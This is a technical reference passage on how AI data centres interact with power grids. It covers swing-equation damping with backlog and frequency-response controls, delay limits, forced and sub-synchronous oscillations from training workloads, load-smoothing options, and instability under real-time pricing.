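A dot over a symbol means its rate of change. The generator's speed is $\omega$, in radians per second, and $\omega_0$ is its normal value, equivalent to 60 Hz. The angle $\delta$ measures how far the generator is ahead of the main grid. The turbine supplies power $P_m$, the data centre takes $P$, and the line carries $P_{\max}\sin\delta$ to the grid. Any power left over speeds up the rotor, whose inertia is $J$. The line acts like a spring, because a generator that gets ahead exports more power and slows down again.

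The last term provides damping, which makes oscillations die away if it is positive and grow if it is negative. This version of the swing equation comes from *Nonlinear Analysis of an Improved Swing Equation* (Monshizadeh, De Persis and colleagues, 2016). It uses the generator's actual speed in places where the usual version substitutes the normal speed, which makes little difference for small disturbances.

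The other two equations describe the data centre:

$$\tau\dot P = P_0 + \alpha q + \beta(\omega-\omega_0) - P$$

$$\dot q = \lambda - \kappa(P-P_0)$$

Here $q$ is the backlog, $\lambda$ is the rate at which work arrives, and $P_0$ is the fixed demand from equipment such as cooling. Each unit of computing power completes $\kappa$ units of work per second. Power moves towards its target with a time constant $\tau$ of half a second, so half a second after the target suddenly changes, power has moved about 63% of the way to the new value.

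The controller has two settings. The backlog gain $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data centre raises its power target when work piles up, which protects service. The frequency-response gain $\beta$ sets how strongly the data centre lowers its power target when grid frequency falls and raises it when frequency rises, which supports the grid. This $\beta$ is not the $\beta$ in the area control error.

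Setting all the rates of change to zero gives the state in which the system can rest. Frequency is then normal, and computing power is exactly enough to keep up with new work:

$$\bar P = P_0 + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}, \qquad \bar q = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha\kappa}$$

The second result follows because $\alpha\bar q$ has to supply the computing power $\lambda/\kappa$. Raising the backlog gain tenfold therefore cuts the backlog to one tenth. Dividing the backlog by the arrival rate gives an average wait of $1/(\alpha\kappa)$.

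Neither result depends on the frequency-response gain, so in this model supporting the grid leaves the data centre no worse off once a disturbance is over. This requires frequency to return to normal. The large grid ensures that in the model, but a real system needs automatic generation control to do it.

### When influence runs only one way

If $\beta$ is zero, neither data-centre equation contains the generator's speed or angle, so the data centre's demand affects the generator without being affected by it. The loop is open, and for small disturbances the combined system is stable whenever each half is stable on its own. The data centre can still disturb the generator if its demand keeps changing, as in the model of training cycles in *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (Shenoy, Ajeyemi and colleagues, 2026).

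The data centre can also oscillate by itself. Combining its two equations with $\beta=0$ gives

$$\tau\ddot P + \dot P + \alpha\kappa(P-\bar P) = 0$$

This is the equation of a damped spring, with $\alpha\kappa$ as the stiffness. Power overshoots and swings back whenever $\alpha\kappa$ exceeds $1/(4\tau)$. With a half-second time constant, that happens when the average wait is shorter than two seconds. Because power responds with a lag, the data centre is still drawing extra power when the backlog returns to its resting level, so the backlog falls below that level.

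When $\beta$ is above zero, grid frequency and computing workload affect each other. A fall in frequency reduces computing, so the backlog grows. The backlog term then raises power use again, while the generator may still be running slow.

### How much the data centre damps a swing

Earlier models left out the backlog. Tao and Gadh (2025), in *Fast Frequency Response Potential of Data Centers through Workload Modulation*, added the data centre's response directly to the grid's own damping, so a higher frequency-response gain always meant more damping. When the model includes a backlog, the benefit of a higher gain also depends on $\alpha$.

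The following calculation is this reference's own, using the values from Natarajan and colleagues. Their example is a site with 1 MW of computing capacity that uses 200 kW for computing and 40 kW for everything else. Power is in units of that 240 kW total, and work is in PFLOP, or $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. One unit of power completes about 339 PFLOP per second. The generator's natural swing rate, found from its inertia and the stiffness of the line, is

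$$\omega_s = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\max}}{J\omega_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{0.2}} \approx 3.16 \text{ radians per second}$$

or about one swing every two seconds.

Suppose the generator's speed rises and falls steadily at this rate. For such a signal, taking a rate of change is the same as multiplying by $j\omega_s$, where $j$ is the square root of −1 and stands for a shift of a quarter cycle. Applying this to the two data-centre equations and eliminating the backlog gives the change in power for each unit of change in speed:

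$$\frac{\Delta P}{\Delta\omega} = \frac{j\beta\omega_s}{(\alpha\kappa-\tau\omega_s^2)+j\omega_s}$$

Only the part of this response that is in step with the generator's speed damps the swing. Extra demand while the rotor is running fast takes energy out of the swing, and so does reduced demand while it is running slow. A response a quarter cycle early or late takes out as much energy as it puts back. Power engineers apply the same principle to generators: *Dissipation of Oscillation Energy and Distribution of Damping Power* (2021) defines a machine's damping coefficient as the real part of its change in torque divided by its change in speed. For the data centre, the real part is

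$$\frac{\beta\omega_s^2}{(\alpha\kappa-\tau\omega_s^2)^2+\omega_s^2}$$

With $\beta=2$, the data centre's damping contribution is about 1.59 for $\alpha=0.01$ and 0.024 for $\alpha=0.1$. The generator's damping is 0.16 in the same units. The data centre therefore contributes about ten times as much damping as the generator at the lower backlog gain, but less than a sixth as much at the higher one, even though its frequency-response gain is the same in both cases.

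A high backlog gain nearly cancels the data centre's frequency support because it restores power almost at once. When frequency falls and the controller reduces power, unfinished work starts to accumulate. At $\alpha=0.1$, a very small backlog is enough to restore the power well before the low-frequency half of the swing has ended.

However, lowering the backlog gain too far reduces the damping. The damping peaks at $\beta$ when $\alpha\kappa=\tau\omega_s^2$, which here means $\alpha\approx0.015$. At that setting, the early push from the backlog term exactly offsets the lag in the data centre's power. With almost no backlog control, the damping is only about 0.57.

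At $\alpha=0.1$, the remaining response leads the generator's speed by 84 degrees, nearly a quarter cycle. It therefore follows the rate of change of frequency more closely than frequency itself, as inertia does. This slows the swing but removes hardly any energy from it.

A check at one swing rate can mislead because strong feedback changes the rate at which the system swings. Solving all four equations together, simplified for small disturbances, gives the damping ratio of each oscillation, which is zero if the swings never fade and 100% if the system returns to rest without swinging. For $\alpha=0.01$, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 2 increases the lowest ratio from 12.6% to 18.5%. Each swing is then about 31% as large as the one before, compared with 45% without frequency response. With fast backlog clearing ($\alpha=0.1$), the same change lowers the lowest ratio from 12.1% to 11.3%, so the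 frequency response slightly weakens the damping of small swings.

### How delay turns support into a push the wrong way

In the model, the controller receives the generator's speed instantly. A real controller has to measure frequency, send the result to the site and pass commands to thousands of processors. A delay of $T$ seconds makes the response lag by $\omega_sT$ radians.

At $\alpha=0.01$, the response already runs 27 degrees behind the generator's speed because of the lag in power. A further 63 degrees, or 1.10 radians, would put it a full quarter cycle behind, where it provides no damping at all. At 3.16 radians per second, this takes

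$$T = \frac{1.10}{3.16} \approx 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

With a longer delay, the data centre tends to draw more power when the generator is running slow and less when it is running fast. Its contribution to damping becomes negative, so the controller adds to the swing it was meant to reduce.

This figure comes from a check at one frequency, so it does not prove that shorter delays are safe. When the same delay goes into all four equations, again simplified for small disturbances, the system becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.11 seconds. The strong frequency response has replaced the original swing with a slower one and a faster one, at about 1.4 and 5.9 radians per second. A fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle, so the faster swing is the first to grow.

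| With $\beta=2$ | $\alpha=0.01$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog at rest | 83 PFLOP | 8.3 PFLOP |
| Average wait | 0.29 s | 0.03 s |
| Damping from the data centre at 3.16 rad/s | 1.59 | 0.024 |
| Timing of its response at that rate | 27° behind | 84° ahead |
| Lowest damping ratio in the full small-disturbance model | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| Delay that reverses the damping at 3.16 rad/s | 0.35 s | 0.96 s |
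| Delay that makes the full small-disturbance model unstable | 0.11 s | 0.11 s |

The last two rows differ most in the second column. In this model, the site with fast backlog clearing can tolerate only about a ninth of the delay suggested by testing the natural swing rate alone, which would put the limit at almost a second.

Published simulations of other systems show limits of similar size. *Hyperscale Data Centers as Wide-Area Damping Actuators for Low-Inertia Power Systems* (Shamseldein, 2026) simulates using a data centre to damp a 0.647 Hz swing between two groups of generators. The damping ratio rose from 3.43% to about 6%, but a measurement delay of 443 milliseconds removed the whole gain, and at 500 milliseconds the ratio was below its starting value. The real limit is probably shorter than 443 milliseconds, because the simulation approximates delay in a way that understates the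 lag when delays are long. A delay of 386 milliseconds is already a quarter of a cycle at 0.647 Hz.

The tolerable delay also depends on the form of the controller. In *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* (2016), a delay of only 0.05 seconds made a simple frequency-responsive load controller unstable, while a version with its own internal dynamics stayed stable.

Designers can correct a lag that they know in advance. In *Inter-Area Oscillation Damping in Data-Center-Integrated Power Systems*, Alfatlawi and Nazari (2026) simulated a 700 MW data centre that supports the grid through its UPS without changing its computing load. At the 1.94 Hz oscillation they wanted to damp, the UPS response lagged by 31 degrees. They added a filter that advances the signal and required the real part of the corrected response to be positive, which is the same one-frequency test as above.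 The damping ratio rose from 1.29% to 2.24%. The cooling system did not help, because it responds over about eight seconds and passes on only 1% of a signal at that frequency.

The delay at a real site is uncertain. *GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) measured a median of 97 milliseconds from the arrival of a grid signal until the power of three graphics processors (GPUs) had almost reached its new target. Most of that was the processors settling, which the model's half-second time constant already covers, so the pure delay was only a few milliseconds. That result relied on a small dedicated program that bypasses the ordinary control software. Without the bypass, the median was similar, but the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds, partly because the software paused to clear its memory. Such pauses add pure delay, and a single one could use up the whole 0.11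 seconds.

The 97 milliseconds also excludes the time needed to measure frequency and send the signal, which Shamseldein puts at 30 to 80 milliseconds for utilities' existing measurement networks. A campus would also have to reach far more than three processors. The nearest comparison may be solar and battery plants, where one controller also directs many units. Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, cite communication delays of 9 to 750 milliseconds at such plants, with controllers that take a new reading every 60 to 1,000 milliseconds. They warn that delay and sampling can destabilise a plant's control loop even when the loop would be stable without delay.

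### Larger disturbances

Natarajan and colleagues also simulated disturbances too large for these approximations. They started the system from a moderate rise in frequency and from a severe drop, and tested each of the two backlog gains with both $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$. Frequency response generally made the deviations smaller and shorter, but the higher backlog gain could make the system harder to stabilise.

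They then estimated the region of attraction, which is the set of starting conditions from which the system returns to rest. Their method trains neural networks to find an energy-like quantity that falls along every path within a region, which means the system has to settle. At $\alpha=0.1$, the estimated region was about 150% larger with $\beta=2$ than with $\beta=0$. If that refers to the model's four-dimensional volume, an even expansion would make the region about 26% wider in each direction.

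This gain occurs at the backlog setting where frequency response does not help damp small swings. The two results are compatible because the region of attraction measures how large a disturbance the system can survive, while the damping ratio measures how quickly small swings fade. But the estimate may be optimistic, since the equations put no limits on computing power. At $\beta=2$, a frequency drop of just 0.07 Hz would cut the power target for all the computing to zero until the backlog term responded. A deeper drop could require negative computing power, which no real site can provide.

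### Two data centres on a 14-bus network

The single generator and fixed grid leave out the governors and the other power stations. Cavraro (2026), in *Modeling and Stability of Power Systems With Coupled Data Center and Grid Dynamics*, put the same control rule into a standard test network with 14 connection points. It has three ordinary generators and two data-centre campuses, drawing about 60 and 30 MW, each with a generator of its own. The backlog gains give an average wait of 5 seconds, far longer than in the smaller model. (Cavraro calls the two gains $\gamma$ and $\sigma$; they correspond to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here.)

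Cavraro tracked the system's eigenvalues while changing the gains at the larger campus. Each eigenvalue describes one way the system returns to rest after a small disturbance. Its real part gives the speed of the return, and the system is stable when all the real parts are negative. An imaginary part means the system oscillates as it returns.

Raising only the frequency-response gain improved the damping of oscillations between frequency and the governors, but it also moved the real eigenvalue for backlog recovery closer to zero. A campus that cuts computing more during a disturbance takes longer to catch up afterwards. The extra computing needed to catch up also lowers frequency slightly, which causes the frequency term to reduce power again.

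Raising only the backlog gain sped up this recovery at first, but beyond a certain point the recovery began to oscillate. Further increases made the oscillation faster and less damped. The spring equation for the data centre alone gives the same sequence, with oscillation beginning once $\alpha\kappa$ exceeds $1/(4\tau)$. When Cavraro raised both gains together, the campus supported frequency more strongly without slowing the recovery. A designer therefore has to choose the two gains together, even though one seems to concern only the data centre and the other only the grid.

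In a second test, Cavraro disconnected one of the three ordinary generators. The remaining machines began to replace its output five seconds later and finished 30 seconds after that. The table compares three policies at the two campuses. The frequency figures for the second and third policies come from the approximate reductions Cavraro reports.

| Policy | Lowest frequency, relative to normal | Longest average wait |
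|---|---|---|
| No frequency response | −0.66 Hz | 5.0 s |
| Moderate frequency response | about −0.46 Hz (30% smaller) | 5.4 s |
| Strong frequency response | about −0.33 Hz (50% smaller) | 5.9 s |

Cavraro notes that the first of these drops approaches the level at which grid operators may have to disconnect customers. Less than a second of extra waiting seems worthwhile to avoid that, and the added backlog was gone within about 50 seconds. But the returns diminish, since the first 0.2 Hz of improvement adds 0.4 seconds to the wait and the next 0.13 Hz adds another 0.5.

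### How far the models can be trusted

Both papers simulate simplified networks with constant voltage, so the voltage dips that caused the Virginia load transfers cannot occur. If a real site switched to battery during a fault, the grid would lose the site's frequency response along with its demand. Both papers also place a running generator beside every data centre, while a site with only standby diesels has no such generator to help with frequency control. In the smaller model, the generator produces as much power as the data centre uses, which is why the data centre can affect the generator's swings so much. Neither paper includes communication delay, which was the most damaging factor in the calculation above.

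The computing side is just as simplified, with all the work in the backlog treated as interchangeable and able to wait. Dall'Anese and colleagues point out that a data centre can raise its computing power only if it has work ready to run and free machines. The site in the smaller model has plenty of room because it uses a fifth of its computing capacity. A fully loaded site can only reduce its demand, so it can help with only half of each swing. In Shamseldein's simulations, this limit roughly doubled the share of a small disturbance that remained after 15 seconds, and running the site slightly below full power restored most of the benefit.

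In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) reviewed 160 documents and found that researchers had evaluated frequency response from workloads and UPS systems only in simulation, except for one pilot in which UPS batteries provided reserve power. They also found no model of a specific data centre that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance it had not been fitted to.

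In both papers, the modeller chooses the gains with the grid in mind. An owner who pays for delay and does not benefit from steadier frequency would prefer a high backlog gain and no frequency response. Even a promise to respond to frequency would not ensure useful damping. Both sites in the table on delay have the same frequency-response setting, $\beta=2$, but the one with the higher backlog gain provides almost no damping at the generator's natural swing rate. A grid operator that checked only $\beta$ would miss this difference.

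## How AI training swings can drive grid oscillations

A data centre can make a grid oscillate even when its controls do not respond to grid frequency. If its demand rises and falls at a regular rate, it makes the generators swing at that rate, which engineers call a forced oscillation. Training a large AI model creates this kind of demand because thousands of processors alternate between computing and waiting in sync.

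### Why the processors wait together

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, every GPU processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs then combine their results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a GPU draws close to its rated maximum while computing and can drop close to idle power while it waits. GPUs account for more than half of a server's power, so the whole site's demand resembles a square wave.

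The length of a training step sets the frequency of the power swing. Two-second steps produce a swing at 0.5 Hz, and changing the model or batch size changes the frequency. Programmers can overlap some of the communication with computing, but most jobs still pause at the end of each step. Asynchronous training would remove the pause, but the model would be somewhat less accurate and training would converge less reliably.

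A square wave also pushes the grid at multiples of its own rate. Suppose demand alternates between $P_f$ above and $P_f$ below a middle level, and spends a share $D$ of each step at the higher one. It then contains smooth waves at $h = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ times the step rate, with amplitudes

$$A_h = \frac{4P_f}{h\pi}\,\lvert\sin(h\pi D)\rvert$$

When the two phases are equally long, the even multiples of the step frequency vanish and the third multiple is a third as strong as the first. A job with five-second steps therefore pushes the grid at 0.2 Hz and, more weakly, at 0.6 Hz.

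### Resonance

Generators in one region can swing against those in another, much as two weights joined by a spring do, and each such pattern (a mode) has its own natural rate. The simplest model of a mode under a regular push is

$$\ddot x + 2\zeta\omega_n\dot x + \omega_n^2 x = F\cos\omega t$$

Here $x$ is the change in angle between the two groups of generators, which determines the change in power flowing between them. The natural rate is $\omega_n$, the damping ratio is $\zeta$, and the load pushes with strength $F$ at rate $\omega$. Once the motion settles, its amplitude is

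$$X = \frac{F/\omega_n^2}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2+(2\zeta r)^2}}, \qquad r=\frac{\omega}{\omega_n}$$

The numerator is the response to the same push applied very slowly. When the load swings at the natural rate, $r=1$ and only damping limits the amplitude, which is $1/(2\zeta)$ times the numerator.

Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, use a standard two-region test grid whose weakest mode has a natural rate of 0.624 Hz and a damping ratio of 4.16%. Putting those values into the formula gives the following:

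| Rate of the load's swing | Response, as a multiple of the slow response |
|---|---|
| 0.33 Hz | 1.4 |
| 0.56 Hz (10% below the natural rate) | 4.9 |
| 0.62 Hz (the natural rate) | 12.0 |
| 0.69 Hz (10% above) | 4.4 |
| 1.25 Hz (twice the natural rate) | 0.3 |

If a slow swing in demand moves 10 MW back and forth between the regions, the same swing at the natural rate moves about 120 MW. The flow reaches 95% of that size in about 18 seconds, or 11 cycles, so a training job would only have to swing at that rate briefly to cause a large oscillation.

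In January 2019, a faulty power-station unit in Florida caused a forced oscillation, swinging by about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues point out that the synchronised part of a large training job could be much bigger. Disconnecting a large data centre is also a less attractive remedy, because the sudden loss of demand would itself disturb the grid.

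### Slow swings and fast interactions

The slow oscillations run from roughly 0.1 to 2 Hz. In the lower part of that range, whole regions swing against each other, while above about 1 Hz it is usually neighbouring power stations or units that do so. AI training steps repeat at frequencies in the same range. Mughees and colleagues report that as solar, wind and batteries replace conventional generators, oscillation modes once near 0.5 to 0.8 Hz are moving towards 0.1 to 0.3 Hz, generally with less damping. They also report that NERC, in a May 2026 alert, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations.

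Sub-synchronous oscillations are faster, typically 5 to 55 Hz, and can arise without any regular push. They come from the power electronics between the grid and the servers. A converter such as a UPS rectifier draws more current $I$ as voltage $V$ falls, which keeps its power $P$ constant, so its resistance to small changes is negative:

$$\frac{dV}{dI} = -\frac{V^2}{P}$$

The network and the converter resonate at the frequency where their reactances (the parts of their impedance that store and return energy) cancel. Positive resistance removes energy from an oscillation and negative resistance adds it, so the oscillation grows if the sum of their resistances at that frequency is negative.

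Training can also directly cause power fluctuations in this faster range. Krajacic and colleagues note that power can fluctuate at 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase. In a question-and-answer document from NASPI (2026), a North American forum on grid measurement, a webinar attendee gave a wider range of 5 to 59 Hz. Such fluctuations could twist the long shafts of steam turbines, whose natural frequencies start at about 7 Hz, and prolonged resonance at these frequencies can crack the metal.

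### What instruments have recorded

Published power traces confirm these swings. Choukse and colleagues recorded a large production job on racks of NVIDIA H100 GPUs and found that most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. One of the real traces in Krajacic and colleagues' paper alternates between 50% and 100% of rated load once a second.

The closest field evidence on slow swings comes from Virginia, where power swings of 10 to 15 MW at 0.4 Hz set off overload alarms on a transmission line in July 2025. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 100 MW data centre. Longer records showed that the data centre had been producing the swings before another line went out of service. The outage sent them all down one line, so they seemed to start at that moment, which suggested an unstable grid. The nearest power station,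 with 700 MW of capacity, showed no response because the network beyond that line had spread the swings over many paths.

The paper does not establish what the data centre was computing, but it does show that the rate of the power swings can change. The site's power draw swung at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and most often at 0.2 Hz after that, and each pattern lasted for days. A study done before the site connected could easily have tested the wrong rate.

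One of the faster events was an 11 Hz resonance that appeared near several Meta data centres in 2017. *Data Center Control Against Sub-Synchronous Resonance* (2025) reports that currents fluctuated as far away as the utility's substations. Sentient Energy, a grid-monitoring vendor, gives the frequencies as 49 and 71 Hz, which is equivalent because a 60 Hz current that varies 11 times a second has components at 60 − 11 and 60 + 11 Hz. Sentient attributes the event to voltage control in the servers' power supplies. Shah, in *Data center power system architectures and modeling considerations*, dates it to 2018 and says the problem was over by 2020. Meta now has specifications for how its equipment may respond at each frequency.

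A 14.7 Hz oscillation on Dominion's grid lasted about two hours one summer night. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) traced it to a data centre on a 115 kV network, where staff at three substations had noticed flickering. Four units at a nearby hydroelectric plant had shut down at 2:05 am, which weakened the local grid. The oscillation stopped soon after a voltage-control device began absorbing reactive power at about 3:58 am. This is consistent with a converter tuned for a stronger grid, though Dominion could only make "educated guesses about what is behind the meter". Mughees and colleagues date the event to 2022–2023, while *Data Center Control Against Sub-Synchronous Resonance* dates it to 2024 and attributes it to the input stage of the UPS.

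Fixed converter controls therefore seem to have caused both fast events, so these events provide little evidence about training cycles and none about learning agents. None of these records shows a training job driving a natural mode of the grid into resonance.

Measurements may also understate the problem. Utilities mostly watch for oscillations with phasor measurement units, sensors that report voltage and current tens of times a second. NASPI warns that the sensors' filters can shrink fast oscillations in the data, making the grid look healthier than it is. In simulations, *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* (2026) found that the sensors can still detect these oscillations reliably if the software searches narrow frequency bands. Utilities can therefore use them to raise an alarm, but a utility that used them to enforce a limit on oscillation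 size would be too lenient.

### What simulations predict

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, added seven 1 GW data centres to a model of the western North American grid with 60.8 GW of demand. They treated 80% of each site's load as steady and 20% as AI work, most of it one large training job whose power fell by an average of 30% in each pause. Training steps lasted from about 0.7 to 2 seconds. Frequency at the generators swung by up to about 0.2 Hz from peak to peak, or roughly 0.1 Hz either side of normal. Frequency rose by about 0.1 Hz in the July 2026 load transfer, but in the model the swings repeated about once a second for as long as the job ran.

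However, the model grid already had unstable modes, including one at 1.06 Hz near the data centres. Even a small disturbance could have started an oscillation there without any AI load, and no operator would knowingly run a grid in that condition. The comparisons between cases are more useful than the absolute figure:

- Halving the generators' inertia raised the swing to more than 0.4 Hz.
- Replacing seven generators with renewable sources lowered inertia even further, but the swing was smaller than in the original case because the unstable mode near 1 Hz had gone.
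- Concentrating the same 7 GW in three larger sites made the oscillations worse.
- Spreading the sites across the grid also made them worse, which surprised Ko and Zhu. The scattered sites could reach more of the grid's modes.

Krajacic and colleagues started from stable grids. In their smallest model, a 150 MW data centre had a weak connection to the main grid, and its demand alternated above and below that level at the local natural rate. When demand swung by 70 MW either way, voltage settled into a steady oscillation. At 80 MW, the oscillation grew until voltage collapsed, even though the mode had a damping ratio of 24.5%. The formula for $X$ cannot predict this collapse because it assumes that the response is always proportional to the swing in demand.

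With a tenth of the generator's original damping, the limit on the load's swing fell to about ±41 MW. Moving the load's rate 10% below the natural rate raised the limit to ±75 MW, and moving it 10% above raised it to ±136 MW. A slight change in the length of a training step could therefore change the limit substantially, but it is hard to know in advance whether a longer or shorter step is safer. In the two-region grid, the most damaging rate fell from 0.621 to 0.571 Hz as the load's swing grew from ±25 to ±75 MW. A job that ran slightly below the calculated natural rate to avoid resonance could end up running at the most damaging rate.

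A larger model with 14 generators included two data centres. When their power demand rose and fell together in the same area, the oscillation was roughly double what one site caused alone. It fell to about 3% of the single-site level when they ran half a cycle apart. Independent jobs would not hold either pattern for long. At 0.60 and 0.61 Hz, for example, they would drift from reinforcing each other to cancelling and back every 100 seconds.

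*Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads* (Maharjan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the faster interactions by comparing four computer models of data centres. The researchers added a small voltage ripple at one frequency after another and calculated each model's resistance from the resulting current. With the UPS in bypass, so that grid power reached the servers almost directly, resistance was positive in all four models. It became negative in three when the UPS converted all the power to direct current and back, but only two of those had negative resistance below 60 Hz. The result evidently depends on how each manufacturer designs and tunes its converters.

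In the model they studied most closely, negative resistance was strongest at light load. Near 40 Hz, it changed from −20 milliohms at 100 MW to −150 milliohms at 10 MW, as expected from $-V^2/P$. Cutting the computing load may therefore be the wrong response to a sub-synchronous oscillation. However, in the only field observation on this point, Sentient describes a 23 Hz oscillation near a large electronic load in Texas in October 2024 that faded as demand fell. In the model, a larger capacitor inside the UPS removed most of the negative resistance without any change to the computing.

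### Who pays for smoother power

Grid operators can add damping on their side, but this seems to be less effective than smoothing the data centre's load. In Ko and Zhu's tests on a model of the north-eastern grid, reducing the AI load's fluctuations by 50% to 90% shrank the oscillations much more than raising the generators' damping by 20% to 80%. The added damping was spread over distant generators, while smoothing reduced the disturbance at its source. The data centre therefore controls the more effective remedy but has less to gain from it than the grid operator does.

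To smooth a site's demand, utilities can limit how fast it changes, how far it moves within a second or so, and how much of its variation falls in a sensitive frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways for sites to comply.

| Option | How it works | Cost to the data centre | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work in software | Runs spare calculations on a GPU whenever training pauses | Less than 5% slower training, plus wasted energy and processor time | A fault in the filler can crash the training job |
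| Power floor in the GPU | Keeps the chip's power above a set level and limits how fast it changes | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power | Still allows swings of about 20% of rated power |
| Batteries in the server racks | Charge during pauses and discharge during computing | Equipment and rack space, with little wasted energy | Starting and stopping a job requires far more storage than smoothing its steps |

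The first two options use extra power during pauses so that demand does not fall. For a job averaging 100 MW, 10.5% more energy is about 92 gigawatt-hours a year, or $4.6 million at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. The GPU feature still leaves about 20 MW of variation in a 100 MW job, so it could not meet a 10 MW limit by itself if the utility set one.

Batteries avoid most of this waste, and the amount of storage needed depends on how long each swing lasts. If power swings 50 MW above and below the average during two-second training steps, the batteries have to supply 50 MW for one second and then recharge, which requires about 14 kilowatt-hours of storage. If the job stops and the utility wants the job's 100 MW load to ramp down evenly over ten minutes, the batteries have to absorb about 8,300 kilowatt-hours, 600 times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using batteries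 for the swings during steps and the GPU controls for starts and stops. Slow ramps matter because power stations can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA.

Some of these tools are now in use. NVIDIA builds the power floor and ramp limits into its GB200 systems. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes filler software that the company has deployed in its cloud. The software sends tiny test tasks to each GPU and times how long they wait, which reveals within about five milliseconds whether training has paused or resumed. Oracle reports minimal loss of performance, but its results are from a synthetic workload on GPUs and do not include power at a site's grid connection.

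The two companies' accounts also differ on how long the hardware feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, say its life is limited but reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and calls the feature impractical in the long term. Oracle is promoting an alternative, so its estimate may be pessimistic, but because the feature wears out, owners have a reason to switch it off whenever the utility does not require it.

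Data centres also benefit from smoothing their power draw. It puts less stress on their transformers and UPS units, and batteries can lower a site's peak demand. Oracle says that data centre operators often cap GPU power until they trust a new job's power profile, so smoothing can also let them use more of the hardware they have bought. But these benefits depend on the site's own equipment, and further smoothing may stop helping the site before the swings are small enough to be safe for the grid. A swing that local transformers tolerate easily can still match the frequency of a natural grid oscillation hundreds of kilometres away.

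The burden can also fall on someone with no relationship to the grid operator. In a rented cluster, the cloud provider usually has to persuade its customer to run the filler software alongside the training job, which slows the customer's training. A 5% loss of speed adds about ten days to a 200-day run.

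## How price-responsive agents can make prices and demand unstable

Electricity prices create a slower feedback loop between data centres and the grid. Every few minutes, a grid operator sets a price based on its latest estimate of demand. Data centres, cryptocurrency mines and batteries with automatic controls then adjust their use to that price, which makes the estimate wrong. If the price is high, demand falls and the operator sets the next price too low. The agents then all increase their use at once, and the operator sets the following price too high.

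### A worked example

Suppose customers use $a - bp$ megawatts at price $p$, while generators supply $cp$. The slope $b$ measures how strongly customers respond to price, and $c$ how strongly generators do. The operator does not know how customers will respond, so it expects demand in the next period to equal demand in the last one and sets the price at which generators will supply that amount:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{a - b\,p_t}{c}$$

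Supply and demand match at $p^* = a/(b+c)$. Subtracting this from both sides shows what happens to an error in the price:

$$p_{t+1} - p^* = -\frac{b}{c}\,(p_t - p^*)$$

The error changes sign every period, and its size grows or shrinks by a factor of $b/c$. The table uses $a = 100$, $c = 1$ and a starting price of 50.

| Period | Price with $b = 0.8$ | Price with $b = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
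| 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 58.4 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 34.1 |
| 6 | 54.1 | 59.0 |
| Matching price | 55.6 | 45.5 |

With $b = 0.8$, the error falls below 1 after eight periods, or 40 minutes if prices change every five minutes. With $b = 1.2$, the error grows by 20% each period. By period 12 the price is 86, and the formula gives negative demand at that price. If demand cannot fall below zero, the price ends up alternating between 0 and 100, even though every customer uses the right amount for the price it faces.

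### The general result

Real supply and demand curves bend, so the ratio of their slopes changes with the price. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, derived a stability test for curved cases. If customers demand $D(p)$ and generators supply $S(p)$, the maximal relative price elasticity is

$$\theta^*(l) = \sup_p \left| \frac{(p/D)^l\, D'(p)}{(p/S)^l\, S'(p)} \right|$$

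$\theta^*(l)$ is the largest ratio, at any price, of customers' responsiveness to generators' responsiveness. The exponent $l$ determines how responsiveness is measured. With $l = 0$, the formula compares slopes, which gives $b/c$ in the worked example. With $l = 1$, it compares ordinary elasticities, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Prices settle from any starting point if $\theta^*(l)$ is below one for some value of $l$.

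A ratio above one can mean instability because a price error then changes demand more than supply, so the next price has to change by more than the last one did to make generation match demand. But a stable market can also fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio of ordinary elasticities reaches 2, yet the market is stable, as the test with $l = 1.5$ confirms.

Markets below the limit can also be volatile. The theorem caps the average size of swings in supply at $C/(1-\theta^*)$, where $C$ depends on the size of outside disturbances. Raising $\theta^*$ from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples this cap.

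The theorem assumes that customers and generators take the price as given, that no line is congested and no generator reaches its capacity, and that customers do not tell the operator in advance how they would respond. The first assumption is less plausible for large data centres. *Market Efficiency and Capacity Investment under Flexible Price-Making Loads* (Brenner, Deka and Amin, 2026) models them as customers big enough to move prices, who take this effect into account when they shift load.

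The basic result also assumes that the operator uses the last period's demand as its forecast. In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, forecasts that combined several past periods could stabilise the market from starting points near equilibrium up to a ratio of about 3, but could not do so from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05.

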